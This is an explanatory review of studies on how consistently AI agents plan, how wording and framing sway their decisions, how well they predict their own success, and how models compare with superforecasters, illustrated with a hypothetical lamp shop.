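Princeton used one harness for each set of tasks, but changing the harness can change the results. Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, compared three harnesses on the same questions and found that the choice of harness changed a single model's accuracy by up to 28 percentage points. "The same situation" therefore has to include the same harness, since an update to the harness can change an agent's plans even when the model and the request stay the same.

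### The same actions in a different order

Two runs can reach the same result by different routes. Rabanser and colleagues compare the routes in two ways. They compare the share of each type of action in the two runs using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when the shares are identical and 1 when the runs have no type of action in common. They compare the order of actions by counting the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one sequence into the other, then dividing by the length of the longer sequence. The score for each comparison is 1 minus the average difference between pairs of runs.

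Suppose the shop's agent reads the price list, counts the stock and places an order. In a second run, it counts the stock, reads the price list and then places the order. The two runs score 1 for kinds of action because they contain the same kinds. They score 0.33 for the order of actions because turning one sequence into the other means replacing two of the three actions.

Across the 15 agents in the tracker, the averages are 0.84 for kinds of action and 0.70 for order. The researchers call this a "what but not when" pattern and take it as a sign of unstable planning. However, under these formulas the score for order can never be higher than the score for kinds, because any difference in the mix of actions also makes the sequences differ. Only the size of the gap is informative. A different order may also be harmless. For example, the agent can count the stock before or after it reads the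 prices, as long as it does both before restocking.

Agents also varied in how much time, money and computing they used for the same task. Their scores for this on GAIA correspond to a typical spread between runs of 26% of average use for the steadiest agent and 62% for the least steady. An owner who pays for each run would find it hard to budget for the least steady agent.

### Leaving the usual path

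Some differences in plan between runs may cause failure. For each task, Lee identified the tools that appeared in more than half of successful runs, counting only runs by models from other developers. Lee then scored how closely a run matched this usual set by dividing the number of tools the run and the set shared by the total number of distinct tools across the two. If the usual set for restocking has four tools, and an agent uses three of them plus a web search, its score is 3/5, or 0.6.

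Lee compared successful and failed runs by the same model on the same task, so differences in model ability or task difficulty could not explain the result. Successful runs scored 0.06 higher on average. The gap was too small to detect in the first half of the run and became clear only in the last quarter. After an agent used a tool outside the usual set, its next call was 22.7 percentage points more likely to be outside the set than it was after a usual call.

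Lee concludes that small random departures build up and cause failure. The comparison shows that departures and failures go together, but it is less certain which causes which. An agent whose usual method has already failed will probably try unusual tools, which would also produce a gap late in the run. Unusual calls could also follow one another because an agent often uses the same tool several times in a row.

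Lee estimates that if the third of runs that had strayed furthest from the usual set were restarted three-quarters of the way through, their success rate would rise by 8.8 percentage points. This method requires a record of earlier successes on the same task, and the agent must be able to start again, which is difficult once it has sent orders to a supplier.

### How much of the error is random

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured how much of a model's error varies from one attempt to the next. They generally collected at least 30 answers to each question and split the average error into two parts:

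error = bias² + variance.

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much its answers scatter around that average. The quantity of interest is variance as a share of the total error. A share of 1 means all the error is random, and a share of 0 means the model makes the same mistake every time.

One of the benchmarks was SWE-bench, in which an agent repairs real software and automatic tests check the result. If the agent passes a test in a fraction p of its runs, its error on that test is 1 − p, which is the sum of bias², (1 − p)², and variance, p(1 − p). An agent that passes each test in 80% of its runs has an error of 0.2, of which 0.04 is bias² and 0.16 is variance, so 80% of its error is random. An agent that always passes the same 80% of the tests and always fails the rest also has an average error of 0.2, but none of it is random.

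The models were Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all released in 2025. The random share rose as the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. A falling success rate alone would not produce this pattern, because if every software test had the same pass rate, a lower pass rate would make the random share smaller.

The researchers also split the runs on each SWE-bench task at the median number of actions. The longer runs had a larger random share, though the two groups scored about equally well. This supports the link between length and randomness but does not show that the extra actions cause the randomness, because a confused agent may take more actions.

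As the Qwen3 models got larger, the share of error due to variance fell on easy general-knowledge questions. On the hardest questions it tended to rise, though noisily, because bias fell faster than variance. Hägele and colleagues conclude that very capable systems doing complex work are more likely to fail unpredictably, as in an industrial accident, than by steadily pursuing a wrong goal. However, their tests had clear targets, and they warn that a badly specified goal would add to bias.

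When the researchers averaged the probabilities from E answers by o4-mini, variance fell roughly in proportion to 1/E and bias stayed the same. The shop's owner could use this by asking for ten plans and comparing them before acting, but cannot place ten real orders and average the results.

### The same request in other words

In the results so far, repeated attempts at a task used the same prompt, except on the multiple-choice questions in *The Hot Mess of AI*, where each attempt came with different worked examples. In practice, two people rarely phrase a request identically. Rabanser and colleagues had GPT-4o write five versions of each task's instruction as a hurried person might type it, with abbreviations, typos and missing words. They divided the accuracy on the reworded tasks by the original accuracy and capped the result at 1.

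In Princeton's GAIA results, rewording the question hurt agents' accuracy more than faulty tools did. Fourteen of the 15 agents kept at least 95% of their accuracy when tools sometimes returned errors or timed out. Only two did so when the question was reworded, and the lowest kept 66%. Rewording also affected some models more than others. On τ-bench, GPT-5.2 kept 87% of its accuracy and GPT-5.5 kept all of it.

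Rewording the request usually hurt performance more on GAIA than on τ-bench. Rabanser and colleagues suggest this is because an airline agent in τ-bench has few valid actions, so a slightly different reading of the request often leads to the same booking. On GAIA, a different reading may lead to a different web search, and later steps build on its results.

Some rewordings also change the task. One original question asks for the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. A rewritten version names France and Paris, so the agent no longer has to identify them. Because the score is capped at 1, it doesn't show any improvement from such help. The score also compares only total accuracy, so an agent that solved different tasks after the rewording could still score 1.

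### A 60% chance of success or a 40% chance of failure

A framing effect is a change of decision caused by describing the same facts and options differently. Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) tested for this in *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, using 240 decisions about health, money, careers and legal claims. Each scenario appeared with success probabilities of 20%, 40%, 60% and 80%. One version of each prompt gave the chance of a good outcome, such as 60%, and another gave the chance of not achieving it, such as 40%. The model had to answer yes, no or uncertain.

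Across seven models, the answer differed in 32.4% of cases between the version that described the chance of success and the version that described the chance of failure. The rate was 21.6% for Qwen3-VL-235B, 22.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 33.4% for GPT-5 and 63.3% for GPT-4o-mini. In 98% of the changes, one of the two answers was "uncertain". Models switched between yes and no in only 0.6% of all cases. Most often, a model answered "uncertain" when it read about the chance of success and "no" when it read about the chance of failure.

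Whether the shop's agent answers "no" or "uncertain" can still affect the plan. If it is uncertain about a supplier, it may ask the owner or look for more information, but if it answers "no", it may drop the supplier without telling anyone.

Some of these differences could be ordinary variation between runs. To check, the researchers rewrote 32 of the scenarios in a conversational style and gave each version to three of the models three times. Answers to the same version differed in 7.1% of comparisons, while answers to opposite versions differed in 34.3%. The wording therefore accounts for about 27 percentage points of the second rate.

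The most effective remedy was to state both the 60% chance of success and the 40% chance of failure in the prompt. This reduced the share of answers that differed between the two versions from 34.2% to 6.7%, close to the ordinary variation between runs. Telling the model to work out both probabilities itself and base its answer on them reduced the share only to 22.8%. A harness could automatically add the missing probability whenever a request contains only one.

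The study measures only whether the advice stays the same, and neither remedy makes the advice correct. Most of the scenarios have no single right answer because they do not specify what the person values.

### Two prompts that are not quite equivalent

*Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) reports a much larger effect. Wang and Zhang gave 82 models two descriptions of a vote between options A and B, and ran each description 20 times per model. The models chose B in 4.3% of trials with the first description and 68.8% with the second. The three Mistral models went from never choosing B to always choosing it, while the DeepSeek models went only from 25% to 35%.

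In the first description, anyone who chooses A survives, and anyone who chooses B dies if fewer than half choose B. In the second, those who choose B die if more than half choose A, and everyone survives if more than half choose B. Wang and Zhang treat the two as logically equivalent and use a table of outcomes to show it.

The table includes some outcomes that the prompts omit. The first prompt does not state that people who choose B survive when B has enough votes. The second does not state that people who choose A survive when A wins, and it does not cover a tie. A reader can infer most of this, but the first prompt guarantees that A is safe, while the second guarantees safety only if B wins.

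The vote also differs from an ordinary decision because the best choice depends on what other people do. Choosing B is safe only if at least half of them choose B too. If the other voters have read the same prompt, its wording is evidence about how they will vote. The second prompt emphasises that everyone survives if B wins, so a voter can reasonably expect more people to choose B. A model that switches to B may therefore be reasoning well.

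The experiment shows that wording can drastically change models' choices, since random variation could not plausibly produce a shift this large and consistent. It is weaker evidence that the models ignored the logic of the problem. The gain-loss study tests that better, because both prompts in each pair give the same probability and the result does not depend on other people's choices.

### Values, timing and vivid detail

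Framing can involve more than probabilities. In *Framing Matters*, Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2026) built the FRAGILE test set from moral dilemmas, medical emergencies, court cases and conflicts between personal duties. They changed the descriptions by emphasising particular values, such as safety or free expression, by presenting one option's consequences as immediate and the other's as long-term, or by describing an option more vividly. They also used plain paraphrases for comparison.

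The main tests used three small models with 7 or 8 billion parameters: Llama 3.1, Mistral and Qwen2.5. These are averages over the three:

| Change to the description | Decisions that changed | Decisions that changed after a plain paraphrase |
|---|---|---|
| Emphasis on particular values | 41% | 20% |
| Immediate or long-term consequences | 30% | 20% |
| Vivid detail | 13% | 15% |

Vivid detail had no more effect than plain rewording. The other two changes had clear effects, but they also come closer to changing the facts, so some of the changed decisions may be reasonable. In one example, "a post with harmful ideology" becomes a contested idea that raises an open debate, and whether the post is harmful may be what the model has to decide. Timing can also be relevant. If a supplier's discount applies now and its delays will begin in six months, a planner should take the dates into account.

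The researchers first found out which option each model preferred, then wrote the new description to favour the other one. The figures therefore show how easily someone could push a model away from its first choice. Ordinary differences in phrasing would probably do so less often.

Existing remedies, such as instructing the model to be objective, did not help and sometimes increased the number of changed decisions. Hwang and colleagues developed VALIGN, a method that gives the model a stable set of values to refer to, shifts its internal state towards the decision that fits those values, and removes the parts of that state that respond to timing and vividness. It consistently reduced changed decisions in the models they tested. VALIGN requires access to a model's internals, so the shop's owner could use it with a downloadable model but not with one available only through a company's servers.

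### The same advice for every company

A model could pass every test so far by giving everyone the same answer. The "trendslop" study of March 2026 found that models giving business advice made the same fashionable recommendation whatever the company's circumstances. Such a model stays consistent even when the question is reworded, but its advice is wrong for any company that needs something else. This error is bias in the terms of *The Hot Mess of AI*, so repeating the question does not reveal or reduce it.

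Models can be too sensitive to wording and also too insensitive to facts. In the lamp shop example, supplier A has raised its price to £16, and the shop should move to supplier B if the chance that the rise will last is above 37.5%. Suppose the owner asks about a 60% chance and a 20% chance, each worded in two ways. One imaginary model chooses B whenever the prompt mentions the rise lasting, whatever the chance. Another always recommends A, even when the chance is 60%.

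| What the prompt states | Right choice | Model that follows the wording | Model with fixed advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% chance that the rise lasts | B | B | A |
| 40% chance that the price falls back | B | A | A |
| 20% chance that the rise lasts | A | B | A |
| 80% chance that the price falls back | A | A | A |

Each model is right half the time. If the owner changes only the wording, the test exposes the first model's sensitivity to wording, and the second model gets a perfect score. If the owner changes only the probability, neither model changes its answer, even though the right choice changes. The first model is so sensitive to the wording that it doesn't respond to the facts.

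A useful test has to vary both the probabilities and the wording, and compare the answers with a known right choice. Zhang and colleagues' prompts already combine four probabilities with opposite wordings, so adding a clear payoff to each scenario would be enough to measure both faults. In the shop example, a good planner would choose the same supplier in the first two rows of the table and a different one in the third.

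Making answers more consistent across different wordings could also make a model worse at responding to changes in the facts. If training or a harness rewarded a model only for giving the same answer to different prompts, a model that always gave the same advice would earn the full reward. To prevent this, the training examples would need to include pairs of prompts in which a small change of fact calls for a different plan.

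### From single decisions to long plans

The framing studies all tested single decisions, and the trendslop result concerns advice rather than a plan an agent carried out. Princeton's tasks and SWE-bench involve a series of actions, but Princeton stopped each run after five minutes on τ-bench and ten on GAIA. The tasks Lee analysed averaged about 20 rounds of tool use. For plans that last hundreds of simulated days, the best evidence is the spread between CEO-Bench runs, in which GPT-5.6 Sol made more than $10 million once and went bankrupt twice. Those runs all started from the same prompt, so they do not show how much more the results would vary if the wording changed.

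Small differences could add up over a long plan. Suppose two copies of the shop's agent choose a supplier every month, and their choices differ as often as the answers in the gain-loss study. With the same wording, they would disagree 7.1% of the time and make the same choice in all twelve months in 41% of years. With opposite wordings, they would disagree 34.3% of the time and match in all twelve months in less than 1% of years. These yearly figures assume that each month's choice is independent, which is unlikely, because wording that sways a model in January will probably sway it the same way in February. The two agents would then match for the whole year more often than these figures suggest, but in years when they differed, they would differ in more months.

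An agent's first choice may also matter less as a run goes on. The agent reads invoices and stock counts that do not repeat the wording of the owner's request, which may help it recover from a poor start. Lee found some evidence of this in tasks that a model solved in some runs but not others. The model's first choice of tool did not predict whether a run would succeed, and runs that began with a tool it chose less often for that task still succeeded 51.3% of the time.

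Wording probably has a larger effect when the agent has more freedom, as the difference between GAIA and τ-bench suggests. A restocking agent with two approved suppliers and a fixed budget has few ways to act on a different reading of the request. An agent that chooses which products to sell has many more, and its early choices determine which evidence it sees later. For example, an agent that never stocks desk lamps won't find out whether customers would have bought them.

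A direct test would run the same long shop simulation many times with two equivalent opening requests, and compare the final results as well as the plans. Two runs may use different suppliers but earn the same profit, so the inconsistency costs the shop nothing. Others may follow nearly identical plans until one late order determines whether the shop can pay its bills.

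## Can models tell how likely their own plans are to succeed?

Inconsistent results matter less if the agent can predict which of its runs will fail. The lamp shop's owner could then check the doubtful plans and let the others go ahead. Rabanser and colleagues found that newer models had better calibration, meaning their confidence was closer to their actual success rate, but were no better at discrimination, which is separating the runs that will succeed from those that will fail.

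### Confidence in a step and confidence in the outcome

An agent can state how likely its next step is to work, or how likely the whole task is to succeed. In January, the shop's agent might be 99% sure that its order for 100 lamps will go through, but only 60% sure that the year's profit will reach £14,400.

Only the second kind of confidence has a clear meaning when many routes can succeed. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, points out that several different actions may be right at the same step, as when the shop's agent can count the stock or read the prices first. The run as a whole, however, either reaches its goal or doesn't. Confidence at step t should therefore match

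P(Y = 1 | hₜ),

the chance that the run ends in success (Y = 1), given the history so far. This chance also depends on the agent, because a strong agent may recover from a position in which a weak one would fail.

Researchers can estimate a plan's chance of success by restarting an agent repeatedly from the same point and counting its successes. Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* for 107 failed runs by two open models on SWE-bench, a set of software repair tasks. They also asked four leading models to mark the step where each run first went wrong. At 66% of the marked steps, the agent's chance of success did not fall.

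Early research on confidence used single questions. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath et al., 2022) found that large enough models were roughly calibrated on multiple-choice questions, given suitable prompts, according to *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026). Such questions give the model all the options, whereas an agent has to predict its own later actions and how its surroundings will respond.

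### Predicting success before and during a task

Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta to predict their own success at programming. They began with 1,140 short tasks and asked for each prediction before the model attempted the task. Every model overestimated its success rate, although most were better than chance at predicting which tasks they could solve. More capable Claude models were less overconfident, but the GPT and Llama models showed no such trend.

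The researchers then gave ten models 499 longer tasks from SWE-bench, allowing up to 70 tool calls per task, and asked each model after every call how likely it was to succeed. All ten were overconfident, and every Claude Sonnet model became more so as it worked, although the researchers had expected the estimates to improve as the models learned about the task. Only GPT-4o, the weakest model in this test, became much less overconfident. Four models' estimates separated successes from failures significantly better after finishing than after the first tool call, but the other six showed no significant improvement.

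The Sonnet models' confidence rose quickly on tasks they went on to solve and slowly on tasks they went on to fail. Early in the run, this difference helped separate the two groups. Later, confidence in the failing runs caught up, and confidence scores separated the two groups less well than they had at the start. Barkan and colleagues did not test why confidence kept rising in failing runs. It may have risen because signs of progress, such as edited files, build up whether or not the solution is right.

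Reviewing finished work can help. Several Sonnet models gave much better ratings after reflecting on their submissions. But *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026) reports that, after finishing, Gemini predicted success in 77% of tasks but succeeded in 22%. Agents tended to be best calibrated when asked to look for bugs in their work, but they were still overconfident.

Models that reasoned before answering were no better at predicting their success on the SWE-bench tasks than models that did not. The newest models Barkan and colleagues tested were Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1, so the results may not hold for models available in December 2026.

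### A sound decision based on a false estimate

Overconfidence can lead to losses when failure is penalized. In another experiment, Barkan and colleagues offered each model a series of nine programming contracts. A model that accepted a contract earned $1 if its code worked and lost $1 if it didn't. They chose the tasks so that the model could solve half of them on average. A model that accepted every contract would earn nothing on average, while one that accepted only those it could solve would average 50 cents per contract offered.

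Suppose a model accepts any contract that it gives at least a 70% chance of success. It rates one at 80%, so it expects to earn

0.8 × $1 − 0.2 × $1 = $0.60.

If the model's true chance of success is 40%, it will instead lose 20 cents per contract on average (0.4 × $1 − 0.6 × $1). Over nine such contracts, its estimates predict a gain of $5.40, but the average result is a loss of $1.80. The rule for accepting contracts is sensible, and applying it with an accurate estimate would have led the model to reject all nine.

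Barkan and colleagues looked for the confidence threshold that best separated the contracts each model accepted from those it declined, allowing the threshold to depend on how much the model had earned so far. These thresholds accounted for nearly all the decisions. The researchers conclude that the models decided roughly rationally given their estimates of success, but that those estimates were too high.

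This is a fairly weak sense of "rational". The researchers also worked out how much each model seemed to value money, using the fact that a rational agent is indifferent to a contract exactly at its threshold:

p × u(w + 1) + (1 − p) × u(w − 1) = u(w),

where w is the money earned so far, u is its value to the model and p is the threshold. They found that u always rose with w, as it should for a rational agent. But the equation guarantees this for any threshold between 0 and 1, so the result adds nothing to the finding that the thresholds were consistent.

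Some models learned from their failures. By the fifth of the nine contracts, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting about half of them, and its profits rose, although it got no better at telling which tasks it could solve. GPT-4.1, however, hardly changed its behaviour over the nine contracts and earned about nothing.

A small drop in confidence can have this effect. For example, a model might rate the tasks it can solve at 85% and the others at 75%. With a threshold of 70%, it accepts everything and earns nothing on average. If all its ratings fall by ten points, it accepts only the tasks it can solve and earns 50 cents per contract offered. The model already ranked the tasks perfectly before the drop, but the ranking made no difference while every rating was above the threshold.

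### Confidence in a search that the agent later abandons

Li, Yu and colleagues (*Last Step Matters*, August 2026) examined when a model's confidence becomes informative during a long task. They tested five open models: GLM-4.7, DeepSeek-V3.2, Kimi K2.6 and two versions of Qwen3.5. The models answered hard research questions by searching the web and reading pages, with up to 80 tool calls per run. The questions came from BrowseComp, which asks for obscure facts, its Chinese counterpart BrowseComp-zh, and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions. Each model attempted each question eight times.

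The analysis of progress covers runs of at least 11 steps:

| | Halfway through | At completion |
|---|---|---|
| Mean stated confidence | 77% | 65% |
| Runs that succeed | 31% | 31% |
| ECE | 0.46 | 0.34 |
| AUROC | 0.60 | 0.85 |

The agents' ratings at completion separated right answers from wrong ones well but were still far too high. In both columns, the ECE equals the gap between mean confidence and the success rate, which can happen only if the agents were overconfident at every level of confidence, including when they expressed doubt.

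Halfway through, the ratings were only slightly better than guessing. Measures based on token probabilities did no better, and neither did combining them with stated confidence. Even nine-tenths of the way through, no measure had an AUROC above 0.70.

The halfway figures come from the main prompt, which asked the agent how likely its next step was to find relevant information, not how likely the task was to succeed. An agent could be right to expect a useful search 77% of the time and still answer only 31% of the questions correctly. Li and colleagues also tested one model, the larger Qwen3.5, with two prompts that asked about the final answer. Its ratings again separated successes from failures poorly early on and much better at the end. The wording alone therefore probably does not explain the poor early results, but it may explain some of the apparent overconfidence at the halfway point.

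Li and colleagues attribute the weak early ratings to path switching, in which an agent gives up one line of search and tries another. In one example, the agent had to identify a former headmaster who taught a future Nobel laureate and later became an ambassador. It first searched for headmasters who became ambassadors, and its early confidence ratings of 65% to 70% described that search. It then dropped that approach and searched for the Nobel laureate, before finally combining the clues and finding Francis L. Bartels.

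Agents switched approaches at least once in 87% of BrowseComp runs, and 8.5 times per run on average. Li and colleagues identified switches by counting phrases such as "let me try a different approach", but this method missed about a quarter of the switches that people identified. Confidence had almost no correlation with success before the last switch (below 0.15), but the correlation was between 0.3 and 0.5 five steps after it.

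This evidence fits the explanation but does not prove it. Steps after the last switch also come later in the run, when the agent has gathered more information. On Humanity's Last Exam, early confidence also predicted success poorly, even though only 37% of runs contained a detected switch, so switching is probably only part of the reason.

The pattern was weaker in programming. Li and colleagues ran three of the models on TerminalBench 2.0, a set of tasks in which the agent types commands into a computer. Halfway through, the AUROC ranged from 0.66 to 0.78 across the models. Agents switched approach less often on these tasks, perhaps because their commands change files, which limits what they can do next. The shop's agent is similarly limited, since returning 100 lamps is harder than abandoning a web search. Its early confidence may therefore be more informative than a research agent's, though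 nobody has tested this in a simulated shop.

A second model can sometimes predict an agent's failure earlier than the agent itself can. GLM-5.1 monitored GLM-4.7's BrowseComp runs for signs such as repeated failed searches. At the halfway point, its warnings had an AUROC of 0.68, compared with 0.56 for GLM-4.7's own confidence. By the end, GLM-4.7's confidence was more accurate, with an AUROC of 0.93 compared with 0.81 for GLM-5.1's warnings.

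### Restarting after the end or stepping in midway

If confidence is informative only at the end, a harness might do better to let the agent finish before deciding whether to step in. Li and colleagues compared two existing methods. The first makes the agent stop and reconsider whenever its confidence in a step falls below 80%. The second lets the agent finish. If its final confidence is below 90%, the method restarts the task and tells the agent that its previous answer was probably wrong, allowing up to ten attempts.

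Restarting gave more correct answers for a similar number of steps, with both models tested and on all three question sets. Accuracy also rose with each additional attempt.

The error rates help explain why. An 80% threshold at the halfway point would flag 62% of the runs that were going to fail, but about a third of the runs it flagged would have succeeded. A 90% threshold at the end flags 76% of failed runs, and only 12% of all those flagged had the right answer. Stepping in midway may also interrupt an agent that was about to change direction on its own.

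When confidence is low, one method prompts the agent to reconsider and the other starts again, so the experiment does not show that timing alone made the difference. To isolate timing, the researchers would have to restart some runs midway and others at the end. They would also have to compare confidence-based restarts with random ones to measure how much of the gain comes just from having more attempts.

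If the agent gives a low confidence rating in December, the shop cannot run the year again. In January, the shop could ask the agent to write a full plan, rate it and start again if the rating is low. But that rating would be a forecast of the coming year, whereas Li and colleagues' agents rated answers they had already found.

### Is it a hard task or a bad attempt?

An agent can have a high AUROC without being able to tell when a run is going wrong. For example, suppose an agent succeeds in eight of ten runs of an easy task and two of ten runs of a hard one. If it rates every easy run 90% likely to succeed and every hard run 30%, its AUROC over all 20 runs is 0.80 because it rates the easier task higher. Within each task, its AUROC is 0.5, no better than chance, because successful and failed runs get the same rating.

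Task difficulty alone can predict agent failure about as well as some systems that monitor the agent as it works. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) cites a predictor for SWE-bench that uses only fixed properties of the task and reaches an AUROC of 0.841 before the agent takes its first step.

Before giving the agent a job, an owner needs to know whether the job is too hard for it. To decide whether to stop a run, the owner needs to know whether another attempt would go better, because a second attempt will probably fail too if the task itself is the problem.

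Li and colleagues partly checked for the effect of question difficulty by sorting GLM-4.7's BrowseComp questions into three groups by how many of the eight runs succeeded. Within each group, the AUROC was between 0.49 and 0.57 just before the last switch and between 0.74 and 0.82 five steps after it. Difficulty alone therefore does not explain the improvement. However, the groups are broad, so some of the later scores may still reflect differences between questions.

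### Scoring the whole run

*Agentic Confidence Calibration* (Zhang, Xiong and Wu, January 2026) introduced Holistic Trajectory Calibration, which estimates an agent's chance of success without asking the agent. The method computes 48 numbers from the probabilities the model gave to its own tokens during the run. These describe how the probabilities changed between steps, how much they varied within a step, what they were at the start and end, and how long the run was. A logistic regression, trained on a few hundred runs with known results, weights these numbers to produce the estimate.

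| Questions | ECE, stated confidence | ECE, new method | AUROC, stated confidence | AUROC, new method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (facts) | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.66 | 0.75 |
| GPQA (graduate science) | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 0.66 | 0.03 | 0.61 | 0.64 |

The method improved calibration far more than discrimination, the ability to tell which attempts will succeed and which will fail. On Humanity's Last Exam, it mostly learned that the agent rarely succeeds. That is enough for a low expected calibration error (ECE) but does little to help choose between plans.

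The method detects failure only after the run has ended, because it needs the complete record. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a version for unfinished runs could give early warnings, but they have not developed one.

The tests also cannot separate the difficulty of a question from the quality of the attempt, because they use only one run per question. When the researchers combined seven sets of questions, five measures of length, such as the number of steps, gave an AUROC of 0.78 alone, compared with 0.84 for all 48 measures. Agents often take longer over harder questions, so much of the score may reflect difficulty.

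### Training confidence on real outcomes

Hathidara, in October 2026, trained an agent to predict whether its current run would succeed. The agent used Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, and worked in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks. It attempted each training task six times and stated its confidence c at every step. When a run ended, each of these ratings earned a reward of

1 − (c − Y)²,

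where Y is 1 for success and 0 for failure. If the true chance of success is p, the average reward is 1 − p(1 − p) − (c − p)², which is highest when c equals p. With a 20% chance of success, a rating of 80% earns 0.48 on average and an honest 20% earns 0.84.

Hathidara tried four versions of the reward, each with a further term that discouraged ratings from bunching together or going to extremes:

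| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 20% | 19–20% |
| ECE, all steps | 0.42 | 0.05–0.12 |
| AUROC, first step | 0.56 | 0.64–0.70 |
| AUROC, first three steps | 0.69 | 0.74–0.79 |
| AUROC, first three steps, runs of the same task | 0.61 | 0.59–0.66 |

The trained agent predicts early which tasks it will fail, but training made it no better at telling a good attempt from a bad one at the same task. Much of the improvement in calibration came from learning how rare success was. The agent's average confidence fell from 48% to between 8% and 16%, closer to the roughly 6% of steps that belonged to successful runs.

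That 6% is much lower than the 20% of tasks completed because failed runs last longer and so contribute more steps. This difference in length also makes it possible to score well without foresight. Before training, a rule that ranked early steps above late ones had an AUROC of 0.82 over all steps, higher than the agent's own 0.74. Hathidara therefore also reports results for the first few steps, where this rule is no better than guessing.

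In TextWorld, a set of text adventure games, the trained agent improved slightly at comparing attempts at the same task. But its AUROC over the first three steps was still only 0.51, and an agent trained just to state its confidence in the right format scored 0.52.

Other methods also give early warnings. In *Doomed from the Start*, Ruan, Huang and colleagues (2026) predicted failure from a model's internal activations after the first round of interaction. *Don't Blindly Trust It* (2026) predicted it from the text of the first step, in tests that included corrupted tool results. After one step, an agent has seen little except the task, so these predictions may also depend heavily on the task's difficulty, or on visible signs that a tool's output is wrong.

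### Confidence after the environment changes

None of these studies changes the environment partway through a run and checks whether the agent's confidence adjusts. Their tasks also take dozens of steps and give a result soon afterwards, whereas the shop's plan takes a year.

The closest evidence comes from applying a calibrated estimator to a new kind of task. When Zhang and colleagues trained their method on MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions, and tested it on Humanity's Last Exam, its ECE was 0.50, compared with 0.03 when they trained it on the exam itself. Its AUROC was about 0.64 either way, so it ranked the runs equally well, but the version trained on MMLU-Pro greatly overestimated how many would succeed. *Testing-Driven Reliability Audit of Trajectory-Based Early Outcome Prediction for LLM Agents* (2026) notes that a change in the overall success rate is known to worsen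 calibration in this way, and that statisticians have methods to correct it.

Training a model to rate its confidence can also carry over imperfectly to new subjects. *CALIBER* (2026) trained models to rate their confidence in their answers to maths problems, then tested them on other subjects. Calibration improved on most of the new questions, but errors remained. The tests used single questions rather than long tasks.

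Correcting a model's confidence estimates requires recent results, and long plans produce results slowly. *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration* (2026) offers a statistical guarantee that depends on new tasks resembling those used for calibration, and recommends recalibrating on fresh data after the agent is updated. *Adaptive Calibration in Non-Stationary Environments* (2026) analyses forecasters who must stay calibrated while the world changes, but assumes that they see each outcome before making the next forecast. The shop's agent, however, might rate its plan twelve times before it learns whether the first rating was right.

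An ordinary calibration test could also miss the problem. Suppose supplier A's price doubles in one year out of five, and the shop's plan succeeds in 30% of those years and 80% of the others. The plan then succeeds in 70% of all years (0.8 × 80% + 0.2 × 30%). An agent that gives the plan a 70% chance every month is perfectly calibrated over all years, even if it never reads an invoice. But in the years when the price doubles, its ratings from April onwards are 40 points too high. To detect this error, a test would have to take the ratings the agent gave after the invoice arrived and score the years with and without the price rise separately.

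## How sound are the forecasts on which long-range plans rest?

A long-range plan depends on things the planner does not control, such as what suppliers charge and what customers buy. If the forecasts of those things are wrong, the plan may fail even if it is carried out well.

The lamp shop's agent could respond to supplier A's price rise because it was free to change supplier. Suppose instead that in January the shop must commit to one supplier for the year, and that A can still change its price. With A, the shop makes £14,400 if the price holds and £7,200 if it doubles in April. With B, it makes £10,800 either way. If q is the probability that A's price will double, A is the better choice when

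14,400 − 7,200q > 10,800,

which is when q is below 50%. A model that puts q at 30% signs with A and expects £12,240. If the true chance is 70%, the shop earns £9,360 on average, which is £1,440 less than it would have made with B. Nothing the agent does after January can recover the difference.

### How models compare with expert forecasters

ForecastBench, a live benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute, tests models on questions about events that have not happened yet, so the answers cannot be in their training data. Half of the questions come from prediction markets, where people bet on events such as elections, and half from regularly updated data, such as share prices and economic statistics. The institute compares the models with superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of predicting events.

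The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported a Brier score of 0.101 for the best model and 0.081 for superforecasters (lower is better), and projected that models would catch up in late 2026. The institute's later update, *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, reported in July 2026 that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. The leading system, from Cassi AI, searches for recent news and combines forecasts from several models. Systems from xAI and Google DeepMind were close behind.

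The superforecasters made their predictions in 2024, and newer systems answer different questions, so the institute has to adjust for the difference statistically. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that this compares improving machines with a fixed human baseline. Good Judgment has a commercial interest because it sells superforecasters' services, but the institute also acknowledges that the comparison becomes less reliable with time, and it planned a new round with human forecasters for autumn 2026. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* estimated in July that the very best human forecasters were still slightly ahead and that models would match them in about six months.

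A planner also needs to know how much of this skill comes from the betting markets. ForecastBench gives forecasters a recent market price with each market question. A price of 36p for a £1 payout amounts to a forecast of 36%. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) calculated what a forecaster would score by copying that price. Copying scored 70.9 in August 2026, on an index where 100 is perfect and answering 50% every time scores 50. The superforecasters scored 75.6 and Cassi's system 76.6. Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than the price, and none did significantly better after a correction for the number of tests.

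ForecastBench's own baseline models scored 68.1 when given the market price and 51.5 without it. Most of what the lamp shop needs to predict has no market price, so the lower score may be a better guide to how well a model without tools would forecast it.

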